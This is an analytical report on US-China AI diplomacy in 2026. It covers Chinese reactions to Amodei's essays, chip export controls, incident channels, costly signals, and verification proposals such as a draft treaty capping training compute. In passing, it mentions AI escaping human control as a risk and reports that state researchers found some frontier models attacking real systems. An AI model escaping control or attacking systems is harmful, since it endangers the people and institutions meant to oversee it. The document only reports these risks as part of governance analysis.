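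Missile defence was the scientists' clearest success. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defending one's people was moral and that attacking others was the problem. American scientists had been arguing at Pugwash and similar meetings that each new defence would provoke more missiles, and Evangelista shows how Soviet colleagues carried this argument to their leaders. In 1972 Moscow signed the treaty limiting missile defences. He doesn't claim that the scientists did it alone, and cost and the American programme also mattered.

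Evangelista's explanation of when such people succeed fits China fairly well. In the Soviet system it was hard for outside ideas to reach the top, but once a leader accepted one, few others could block it. That leader or the next could drop it just as easily. Xi's phrase about human control may have reached him this way, though it hasn't yet led to anything as specific as a limit on missile defence.

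Chinese and American scientists have held their own arms control talks since 1988, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began meeting with a Chinese group. Twenty years later they published a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms. Experts from Tsinghua and Brookings are now doing similar work on AI terms, which could spare negotiators some confusion over words such as *anquan*.

American politics ended another exchange, in which American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories had worked together since the mid-1990s on matters such as guarding nuclear material. The programme stopped after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Accusations of distillation could also end joint work on AI, since the people who understand the risks best also know the secrets both sides want to protect.

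Talks can at least reveal misunderstandings before they become dangerous. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was showing restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat, a misunderstanding that could arise without either side lying.

### Why AI is a harder case

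Governments owned the nuclear weapons in all these cases, whereas private companies build frontier AI. Anthropic, which is making the most prominent offer, would benefit from parts of it. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors who work in some banks. Karpf objects that banks accept those supervisors because governments require them and can impose large fines. Without such a law, he expects evaluators at an AI company either to be outmatched or to apply for jobs there. Chinese officials are unlikely to have more confidence than American critics that such evaluators could hold Anthropic to its promises.

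There is also less time to reach a deal on AI. Anthropic has cited the inspections under the 1987 treaty as successful verification, but it warned that such systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. The Soviet Union took about eight years to go from rejecting Johnson's freeze to signing SALT I. McGuire estimates that the American lead in AI is less than a year, so a deal that balanced the two sides could be out of date before anyone ratified it.

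The superpowers checked most of their early arms control agreements by using satellites to count missile silos. AI training is harder to check from outside, as the Fudan analysts pointed out. Daley warns that closer monitoring would give each side more confidence but expose more of its secrets, and that clever analysis of the records could expose still more. He also argues that inspection cannot solve the problem of a lead in AI that could become a permanent monopoly, because the leader would have little reason to give it up and the country behind would have little reason to trust a promise to share. Nuclear parity, by contrast, was tolerable because each side could destroy the other however many extra warheads its rival built.

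Nuclear negotiators had also seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests that governments consider radical proposals when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is in crisis, but that future technologies may do no visible harm before governments need to control them. The Hugging Face incident alarmed Amodei, and Chinese writers discussed it, but it hurt nobody.

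The danger from AI could favour agreement more than the danger from nuclear weapons did. A bomb in an American silo threatened the Soviet Union far more than it threatened the United States. An AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it, so a leader who believed in this risk would want to slow down even without a rival. Baruch had no such reason to give up the American bombs. This difference is the best argument that Amodei's warning is more than a bargaining position, but it can persuade only people who already think that losing control is likely.

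## Does the adversarial framing itself cost credibility?

Chinese officials might have found the call for joint restraint in Amodei's September essay easier to believe if the essay had not warned that a Chinese lead would endanger the world. Or they might have distrusted it anyway, because of US export controls, his company's plans to sell shares or their own wish to catch up. This can't be tested directly, but Chinese readers responded in 2026 to several American proposals that differed in tone, author and content. Comparing those responses gives a rough idea of how much tone mattered.

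Adversarial framing usually describes China as a threat and calls for holding it back. But a writer can ask for chip controls in neutral language, or denounce the Communist Party and ask for nothing. The claim that framing damages credibility is interesting only if describing China as a threat does harm beyond that done by the request for restrictions. A Chinese official could also think Amodei entirely sincere and still refuse to slow down, so a refusal doesn't prove distrust.

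### What each explanation predicts

Besides the framing, at least four things could explain why Chinese readers distrust American calls for restraint.

| If distrust comes mainly from | Chinese reactions should | A friendlier tone would |
|---|---|---|
| The adversarial framing | Be harsher towards texts that describe China as a threat, even when the requests are the same | Help noticeably |
| US policy | Follow what Washington does about chips and distillation, whoever is writing | Help little while the policy lasts |
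| China's interest in catching up | Reject any freeze that leaves China behind, and soften as the gap closes | Perhaps win belief, but not a freeze |
| Suspicion of commercial motives | Treat all company heads alike, and trust academics and politicians more | Help little if the speaker sells AI |
| The usefulness of a foreign villain | Be loudest in state media, and quieter in diplomacy and in private | Deprive editors of some quotations |

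All five explanations could be partly true. The villain explanation is the hardest to test, because an editor looking for a villain can find a suitable quotation in almost any source.

Astral Codex Ten suggests another possibility, that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence or in AI that improves itself. It argues that if they did, they would worry more about American models being a year or two ahead of their own. A reader who finds the danger far-fetched will naturally look for another motive behind the warning. But this explanation assumes that a whole country shares one opinion. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an analysis published days before Xi's September visit to Washington, describes Chinese laboratories as no less focused on superintelligence than American ones. It also reports that Xue Lan had recently told state media that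 models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement.

### How different proposals fared

Chinese technology media relayed *The Adolescence of Technology* calmly in January, while state media attacked *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The January essay was at least as hard on the Communist Party, but most Chinese readers never saw that language. Wallstreetcn's translation dropped the paragraph on the party but kept much of the case for chip controls, and Chinese coverage of the essay stayed mostly neutral. This gives some support to the idea that hostile descriptions of the party damage credibility more than arguments for chip controls do. But other differences could also explain the response. Wallstreetcn writes for investors, and in January Amodei wasn't asking anyone to slow down. By September he was, days after US agencies had accused Chinese companies of distillation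 and shortly before a summit.

Anthropic's June appeal is a better test, because the company wanted laboratories in several countries to be able to stop together under the same conditions. Scholars at Fudan University still attributed the appeal to the coming share sale and American power. But they knew that Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories in February and published *2028* only three weeks before the appeal, so they may have carried over their distrust from those earlier statements. In that case adversarial framing damages the author's credibility, and a politer text won't quickly restore it. On the other hand, the Fudan scholars borrowed much of their commercial argument from Americans such as David Sacks, whom Amodei's remarks about the Communist Party had presumably not offended, so people can suspect Anthropic's motives without objecting to what it writes about China.

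On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi should both receive the Nobel Peace Prize if they reached a deal on AI. "This is like a one-page document," he said. His framing was conciliatory, yet the experts Qi quoted four days later made no exception for him. Li Yong thought the "tech giants" had packaged a story to protect the interests of capital, and Ma Jihua thought the rapid progress of Chinese models had made American companies nervous.

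Altman escaped most of the personal abuse. Hu Xijin wrote about Amodei's enmity and dark heart, and *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* singles out Amodei as the executive with whom China was aggrieved. A friendlier offer seems to have spared Altman some hostility without earning him much trust. The comparison is clearly flawed, though, because Altman had backed Amodei's call within hours, which made it easy to group them together, and an interview answer gives critics less to quote than a long essay. Amodei also described China as a threat and asked for an embargo in the same text, so either the description or the request could explain his rougher treatment.

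Senator Bernie Sanders got the friendliest reception. At the end of April he held a discussion on Capitol Hill with Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that he and Xue supported the statement against building superintelligence. Xue said that the first thing to change might be the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, described the event warmly and listed his ideas for "safe zones", in which American and Chinese researchers would recognise each other's standards and monitor risks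 together.

Nearly every explanation in the table predicts this welcome. Sanders didn't treat China as an enemy, but he also had no AI company to promote and wasn't asking for chip controls. The panel talked mostly about joint work on safety, which would not leave China behind. The institute was reporting on its own dean. The case does show that some prominent Chinese experts don't dismiss an American warning about AI as a trick.

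The same tone drew criticism in Washington. Pekingnology records that Fox News reported "scrutiny" of Sanders for cozying up to Chinese officials, and that a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Sanders still urged Trump in September to negotiate with Xi as Reagan had with Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty With* (2026). He may have had more support than the reaction suggested. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quotes Tegmark joking about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", after Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist. But an advocate who gains credibility in Beijing this way may lose it with the American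 officials who make decisions about chips and treaties.

In December, Gao Wen rejected slowing down. His only reported reason was development, which best fits the catching-up explanation. If other advisers agree with him, a proposal for a freeze will fail however politely it is worded. But Gao spoke after months of state media attacks on Anthropic, and putting development first is a very safe opinion to voice in public, so he may have had other reasons.

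### Words, policy and the order of events

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* dates the souring of relations to 8 September, before Amodei's essay, which suggests that his words did not do most of the damage. On that day, US agencies accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry answered at length and threatened to retaliate. Two days after the accusation, Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories were secretly passing their users' requests to Claude to collect its answers as training data. It said some of those users came from the Chinese armed forces and defence companies and had entered surveillance data and weapons plans.

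Amodei's essay came last, and the foreign ministry answered a question about it briefly. The commerce ministry's remark about American "technological hegemony" comes from its answer to the distillation accusations three days earlier, though Stan presented it as a reply to the essay. Ministries seem to have cared most about accusations that could lead to sanctions, which fits the policy explanation. The pattern doesn't rule out that the framing cost credibility, because a ministry has less reason to reply at length to a private citizen than to a foreign government.

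China's position in the race also affects its willingness to talk. According to the same analysis, China has by one estimate one-seventh of America's computing power, and Beijing has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind. It has often asked Washington to relax chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government now thinks Beijing may drop that condition, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April. If the adviser is right, China became more willing to talk as it became more confident, even though Amodei's language about China did not soften in those months. But one unnamed adviser is weak evidence, and a government that wants chips may find it useful to suggest that it no longer needs them.

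Framing is hard to separate completely from policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the US chip controls partly to "compute governance", which means controlling AI by restricting hardware, and to the gradual choice of China as the main target. Many safety researchers favour compute governance. If their warnings about a Chinese lead helped produce the controls, they indirectly caused some of the distrust that the controls create. It is uncertain how much, because officials such as Bessent had their own reasons to restrict China, and Washington overruled Amodei on the H200.

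Judging by these comparisons, the adversarial framing seems to reduce credibility only modestly, if at all. Chinese commentators were suspicious even of American executives who used no hostile language, and advisers such as Gao had preferred development for years. Amodei's language did give his critics lines to quote and helped make him their main target. It probably also made him harder to defend for the friends in technology circles whom Hu Xijin addressed in his second column.

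### The argument among Western writers

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, agreed with Amodei about export controls but did not believe that "an aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes. These views are consistent, since a ban on chip sales has the same effect on China's data centres whatever anyone calls the Chinese government. But if Chinese officials object mainly to the controls, advocating them politely will gain little in Beijing. Mowshowitz's advice might be more useful in the United States, where officials use the race with China as an argument against slowing down.

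Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, has doubts about the controls themselves. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he listed seven assumptions he thinks Anthropic took on faith in *2028*. One is that only two futures are possible, with democracies leading in one and authoritarian governments in the other. Another is that the next two years will decide the contest. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the date has since moved to 2028. His research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly, and that electricity took decades to transform armies. If AI is similar, China will have time to build its own advanced chips, and the controls may only encourage it to do so.

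In a footnote, Ding welcomes Anthropic's interest in safety cooperation, but thinks tighter chip controls "will undermine cooperation", especially if on-chip verification proves useful. Such verification would build checks into the chips so that outsiders can tell how their owners use them. Ding doesn't explain the connection, but a China that makes its own chips would presumably have less reason to accept American checks inside them. He allows that the controls may be worth the harm to cooperation, and mainly wants Anthropic to acknowledge it.

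He also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a model in which each team knows only its own progress. In that model, extra competitors increase the danger when AI is weak but reduce it when AI is more capable.

One of Ding's readers objected that he had not seriously considered how fast AI might improve. Ding's disagreement with Anthropic depends largely on that speed. Someone who expects AI to start designing its own successors within two years will accept a lot of damage to relations with Beijing to be ahead at that moment, while someone who expects the effects to take decades will see little gain from that damage. In June, after Ding wrote, Anthropic reported how much of its code Claude was writing. This makes the short timetable more plausible, but it doesn't refute his point about armies and economies, which may take much longer than a laboratory to reorganise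 around AI.

Lizzi Lee asks what cooperation would look like while Washington restricts China's computing power. Part of the answer is fairly easy, since two countries can report accidents, compare safety tests and keep terrorists from using chatbots to make biological weapons, however unequal their data centres are. A joint slowdown is harder, because it would tend to preserve whatever lead one country had at the start, and the controls are meant to ensure that China is behind. Lee's question is therefore hardest to answer for the kind of cooperation Amodei says he wants.

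Defenders of the chip controls reply that leverage, rather than tone, will get Beijing to negotiate. They argue that if the United States gave up its advantage in chips before a treaty, China would be well placed to race and would have no reason to sign. They compare this to arms control, where countries give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before it. Beijing has also lived with the controls since 2022, so another essay in favour of them should hardly change its opinion of the United States.

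Amodei has long accepted that America can't safely slow down by itself. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if America slowed down alone. On 6 December 2026 he wrote that the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

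Leverage can make Beijing want a deal without convincing it that Washington would stop pressing once the deal was made. Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, try to solve part of this problem by using pressure to get a mutual deal. It is also unclear whether leverage explains Beijing's willingness to talk so far, and each side has an explanation that flatters itself. In May, Bessent said that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because America was ahead, while the Chinese adviser connects Beijing's new flexibility with China's own progress.

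Amodei's defenders can also argue that he believes the Communist Party is dangerous, and that hiding this belief would mislead his readers. Hiding it would also be pointless, because anyone in Beijing can look up what he wrote in January. Chinese critics already call safety a cover for containment, and an advocate caught concealing a wish to hold China back would prove them right. Even Hu Xijin found that Amodei had stated this aim openly.

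This is a good argument against concealment, though a writer can be honest about a belief and still express it briefly or calmly. Honesty doesn't always reassure people either, since a Chinese reader who learns that Amodei sincerely wants China to stay behind may like his plan less even while trusting his word more.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Hostile governments often talk to each other, and some people think they have the most need to. In The Real AI's *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, a panelist passed on advice from people whose country had been through a civil war that you have to keep talking even to your most bitter enemies. Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart official talks on AI, the first since 2024. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit in late September, they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and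 a communication channel for AI incidents.

Expectations for AI at the summit had been higher. On 14 September, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put it at the top of the agenda because of concern about catastrophic risks. In the passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the official announcements, each government gave AI three sentences. The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in or by November, and set up the incident channel. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it AI. Neither passage defines an incident or mentions chips, verification or the pace of development.

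AI was one of many items at the summit. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a visit "marked more by pomp than substance", which also produced coal purchases, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. American officials had most wanted a joint AI working group of people with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. The quoted announcements don't mention one. Before the summit, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University predicted that the two sides would probably not agree on such a group, and that concrete steps might need "some accident or crisis".

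Some of the obstacles had nothing to do with how Americans write about China. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so American officials find it hard to know whom to negotiate with. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier talks, thinks China's "scripted" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject that changes fast. In 2024 the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters, while the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. American officials are also wary of Track II dialogues because, they allege, China sends spies to them.

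The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had used before. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement released after the talks included this. In 2024 the two governments had declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The promise Bessent described would cover far more, but an official could deny that anyone had made it because it was not in any released statement.

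The talks are also weak evidence for the friendly approach. Sanders's panellists had hoped for progress at the May summit, according to Responsible Statecraft, and the presidents then agreed to restart the dialogue. But nothing suggests that the panel was the reason, especially since Bessent, who later led the American side, had attacked it.

The agreements are evidence against the strong claim that hostile language makes cooperation impossible, since the two governments announced a dialogue two weeks after Amodei's essay. They are very weak evidence against the more modest claim that such language makes an offer to give up something important harder to believe. An incident channel is useful even to countries that distrust each other, and either can stop answering it without giving up much. Neither government had to trust the other to hold back its own AI. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears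 about the technology and was not offering to slow down, so the agreements don't show whether Xi would have believed such an offer.

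## What would make a call for cooperation more believable in Beijing?

On 16 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the new rule restricts exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China. American officials were preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Amodei had asked in September for action against China's remote use of foreign data centres, so a Chinese official could reasonably think the rule followed his advice. Better wording would not have changed that, but advocates can still choose what they write, what their companies do, and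 what they ask of governments.

### How to judge a signal about AI

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied research on costly signals to AI, using the four kinds of cost that Quek tested. A public promise to test models ties the sender's hands. Building test facilities is a sunk cost, and accounting for the chips in a data centre over many years is an instalment cost. Research that makes models easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because the money is spent up front but may be recovered later. In a case study of companies that release language models, CSET judged that Anthropic had incurred an instalment cost by holding back the first Claude until a competitor had released something similar. CSET also warned that a company and its government can send contradictory signals, which has been Anthropic's problem in Beijing.

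Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more pessimistic. They ask how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and find that most of the usual signals fail if domination is valuable enough. A government that secretly wanted to dominate would make any up-front sacrifice to avoid an attack while it was still building the system, since it has even more to gain from the delay than a peaceful government. A deposit that the United States would forfeit for breaking its word works better, but an aggressive government would still give it up if domination were worth more. A rival also has to worry that the next president will want something different.

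A slowdown requires less trust than that, because either side can resume work if it catches the other cheating in time, so weaker signals may be enough. The table compares eight options by what the sender gives up, whether an insincere sender could copy them, whether China could observe them, and who in the West objects. An insincere sender is one who wants only China to slow down.

| Option | Cost to the sender | Could an insincere sender copy it? | Could China observe it? | Who objects |
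|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about AI without saying who must lead | Perhaps some influence in Washington | Easily | Yes | People who consider a Chinese lead the main danger |
| Name American failures alongside Chinese ones | Embarrassment, especially over the sender's own failures | With some loss to its own case | Yes | Companies on the list |
| Limit the company's own training | Ground lost to American competitors | A few weeks, easily; a year, hardly | Only with outside checks | Investors and President Trump |
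| Share safety methods and incident reports | Some secrets | Partly, by choosing what to share | Yes | People who fear it will make Chinese models stronger |
| Extend red lines to foreigners | Military and intelligence contracts | Hardly, if it loses the contracts | The wording, but rarely the practice | The Pentagon |
| Use an incident channel | Little until someone reports a serious failure | Easily, at first | Yes | Few people |
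| Tie chip controls to agreed conditions | Some of the lead in computing power | Partly, by changing the conditions later | Yes | Most supporters of the controls, and some supporters of talks |
| Accept verified limits on large training runs | Much of the American lead | Hardly | Yes, by design | The White House, and probably many companies |

### Changing the words

Amodei could keep his appeals for a joint slowdown separate from his argument that America must lead. This would be easy even for an insincere advocate, so it should barely change a sceptic's mind. But it would help people in China who already share his concern, since an adviser could pass on a warning about runaway AI without also passing on an argument for keeping China behind.

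Listing American failures is a stronger signal. Anthropic's case for an American lead depends partly on the claim that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, and a frank account of American accidents weakens that case. An advocate who cared only about the lead would prefer to leave them out. Chinese writers will use such admissions against the United States, as Zhong Yan did with the Hugging Face incident, but that harm is part of what makes the admissions believable. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Hugging Face's chief executive sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company had kept quiet about the attack.

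Amodei's hard line on China did little to protect him in Washington, which is relevant to writers who worry about losing support there. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that within days of Amodei's September essay, which asked for an embargo, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China.

### What a company can do by itself

The obvious step for a company is to slow its own training for longer than Anthropic's six weeks and have an outsider confirm how much computing power it uses. But a company can withhold a model from the public while the state still uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release widely. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access so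 that defenders could prepare. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but the National Security Agency was using Mythos that same month, and Beijing may have seen the decision more as keeping a weapon for one side than as restraint.

For the same reason, red lines that protect foreigners would be among the most persuasive things a company could offer. Anthropic has refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. If it extended the refusal to everyone, it would probably lose intelligence contracts, and an advocate who wanted American dominance would not accept that loss. Patell and Guest similarly suggest that the US government have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. They admit that training often fails to make models follow such documents, and that anyone who holds the model's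 weights can cheaply undo the training. China would therefore struggle to check whether the promise was being kept.

Chinese readers might still pay attention to a company's promises. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. These military researchers regularly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. This makes companies' promises matter more, but it also means a company will be blamed for what Washington does.

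Sharing safety methods is easier to defend in the United States because it makes Americans safer too. During the Cold War, the United States shared the technology of nuclear locks, which prevent unauthorised launches, with the Soviet Union. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes that success to earlier contact between the two countries, and the failure of similar efforts with China and Pakistan to the lack of such contact. It also warns that safety technology often has other uses. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) suggests, as a rough test, that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to have a technique that would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

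Sharing tests for dangerous behaviour with Chinese developers is weak evidence that Americans would slow down, because even an insincere advocate would want Chinese models to be safe. It is still worth doing, since a good test works whatever the supplier's motives.

### Channels and chips

The two governments gave up almost nothing by agreeing in September to set up an incident channel, so the agreement shows almost nothing about their willingness to cooperate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student's prize essay, argues that such a channel enforces itself because both countries are vulnerable to an accident in either. That seems right for a crisis already under way, when silence could lead to a war. It is less convincing for an embarrassing failure that nobody else has noticed. The first government to report such a failure would show its willingness to cooperate much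 better than either did by agreeing to the channel.

Governments can also announce restraint that each had its own reasons to choose. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons this way. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. This approach requires little trust, but it works only where neither side wanted to do the dangerous thing, and both want to do frontier training.

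The most contested option is to relax chip controls conditionally, though proposals differ widely on the conditions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes looser rules for chips that manufacturers can protect against smuggling and misuse. That would reward better engineering, whatever Beijing did about safety. A version aimed at cooperation would instead promise to relax controls once China had met agreed safety terms that outsiders could check. *alesziegler's quick takes*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, goes further and proposes easing the controls early to build the trust that a joint pause needs.

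Supporters of the controls have a good argument against easing them early. China has lived with the restrictions for four years, so easing them now would not repair the damage to trust, but it would give China chips it could use immediately. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks computing power is probably the decisive factor in the contest. He estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Some people who want talks also object. Sheehan would walk out of any dialogue in which China offered safety measures in exchange for chips, because he doubts that a government will do difficult safety work properly if it sees it as a concession.

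His objection is strong for research and testing, which depend on effort. It is weaker for a cap on training, since a data centre that inspectors have found idle meets the cap even if its owner is unenthusiastic. In any case, by December Washington seemed to be moving away from trading the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) presents a choice between trading them and enforcing them robustly, and predicts something in between. The November rule was a step towards enforcement.

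### Checking instead of trusting

All these signals are meant to persuade Beijing that somebody in America means well, while verification is meant to make American intentions matter less. The fullest worked example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

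The draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's r1 needed, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and each could gather its own evidence about the other.

Inspectors would start with the chips:

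1. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and inspections, and track new ones from the factory.
2. Owners move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.
3. Inspectors there, with continuing physical access at first, check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

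The numbers are fairly consistent. Sixteen H100s at their full theoretical speed would take about two years to reach the banned level, and longer in practice, but could reach the monitored level in roughly a week. Small secret projects would therefore still be possible, but not a secret frontier model.

Better software would gradually undermine limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. Their draft therefore restricts research as well, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. This is the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to check, because developing a new idea uses too little electricity to detect.

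Such a treaty would partly answer Hu Xijin's complaint that a slowdown would be a cage for China. Under the draft, the United States could not require China to stop without stopping too and letting inspectors into American data centres. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because they expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips.

The draft also contains export controls, but they apply mainly to countries outside the agreement. China would qualify for supervised access by accepting the same limits as the United States, whereas Amodei's proposed coalition would require it to change how it governs.

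The treaty would still require some trust, because the chips would still exist and a country could leave and quickly start training again. The United States, with perhaps seven times China's computing power, could do so faster, and Beijing would have to trust it not to. Americans also have objections. Scher and colleagues conceded that their plan would give up the US lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and impose costs on industry. They also wrote that neither government was worried enough to sign.

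### Whose chips carry the checks?

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could monitor their own use. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a design in which a secure processor monitors a chip's inputs and outputs and blocks calculations that break the rules. Several countries would set the rules together and could update them later. Patell and Guest note that the technology might need several more years.

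Jeffrey Ding's worry that tighter chip controls will undercut this kind of verification is easy to understand from Beijing's side. A chip that can be reprogrammed after delivery is alarming if only Washington holds the keys, though it would be reassuring if both countries did. Americans have so far proposed such checks mostly as a way to enforce the controls. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make exported chips report their location. Analysts at Fudan University describe it as part of a system through which Washington might monitor how foreign buyers use their chips for as long as they own them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve trust in American technology abroad.

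In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that Chinese leaders already see American chips as a weakness that Washington could exploit at any time, and would rather put up with inferior Huawei chips for a while. If he is right, US export controls are speeding up China's switch to domestic chips, after which American-designed checks will have nothing to inspect there.

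But lifting the controls may no longer prevent this. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that, according to the commerce secretary, China had bought none of the chips Washington had recently cleared for sale. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) found that the decision to sell H200s did not appear to be altering China's drive to develop its own technology. Much of the harm Ding describes has probably happened already. It may be more practical to design the checks jointly and put them in both countries' chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists verification among the subjects that rivals could research together at acceptable risk. Another option is to use human inspectors, who can visit a Huawei data centre as easily as one full of Nvidia chips.

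### What could Beijing do?

Chinese officials, too, call for cooperation without committing to give anything up. Xi's phrase about human control doesn't commit him to anything specific, and the World AI Cooperation Organization that Beijing proposes would give China more say over the rules.

Several actions would be harder to fake. Thorbecke cites a count by the research group Concordia AI that found only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any model in the past year. Regulators could require all of them to do so. The burden would be modest and foreigners could read the results, though developers could easily meet a weak requirement just for show. The state researchers who found that some frontier models attacked real systems could also name those models, particularly if any were Chinese.

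The most convincing act by a Chinese company would be to withhold an open model because it had failed a safety test. Open models win Chinese laboratories customers around the world, and nobody can recall one after release. A company that cancelled a launch and published the reason would show that it was willing to lose customers for the sake of safety. The Chinese government could declare its large data centres and admit inspectors to one. American observers would find this convincing partly because the Ministry of State Security would presumably strongly oppose it.

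None of this would fully satisfy Amodei, because he also fears how the party might use AI against its own citizens. Limits on domestic surveillance would address that fear, but Beijing would treat a request for them as interference.

Talks can provide some evidence even without such acts. Sheehan accepts that Americans can't take Chinese officials at their word when they say they are testing for a risk, but he thinks Americans can soon tell from conversation whether the officials have seriously worked on it. Technical understanding is hard to improvise, so it is closer to one of Jervis's indices than to a promise. It is useful evidence of competence, but not of willingness to stop.

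### What if only one side holds back?

Hawks object that China would exploit American restraint if it didn't have to reciprocate. Beijing could praise an American pause at the United Nations while continuing to train its own models. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. If AI then began to improve itself, the United States might have no chance to correct its mistake. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress in April to "hold the line on export controls". He compared selling China advanced chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race.

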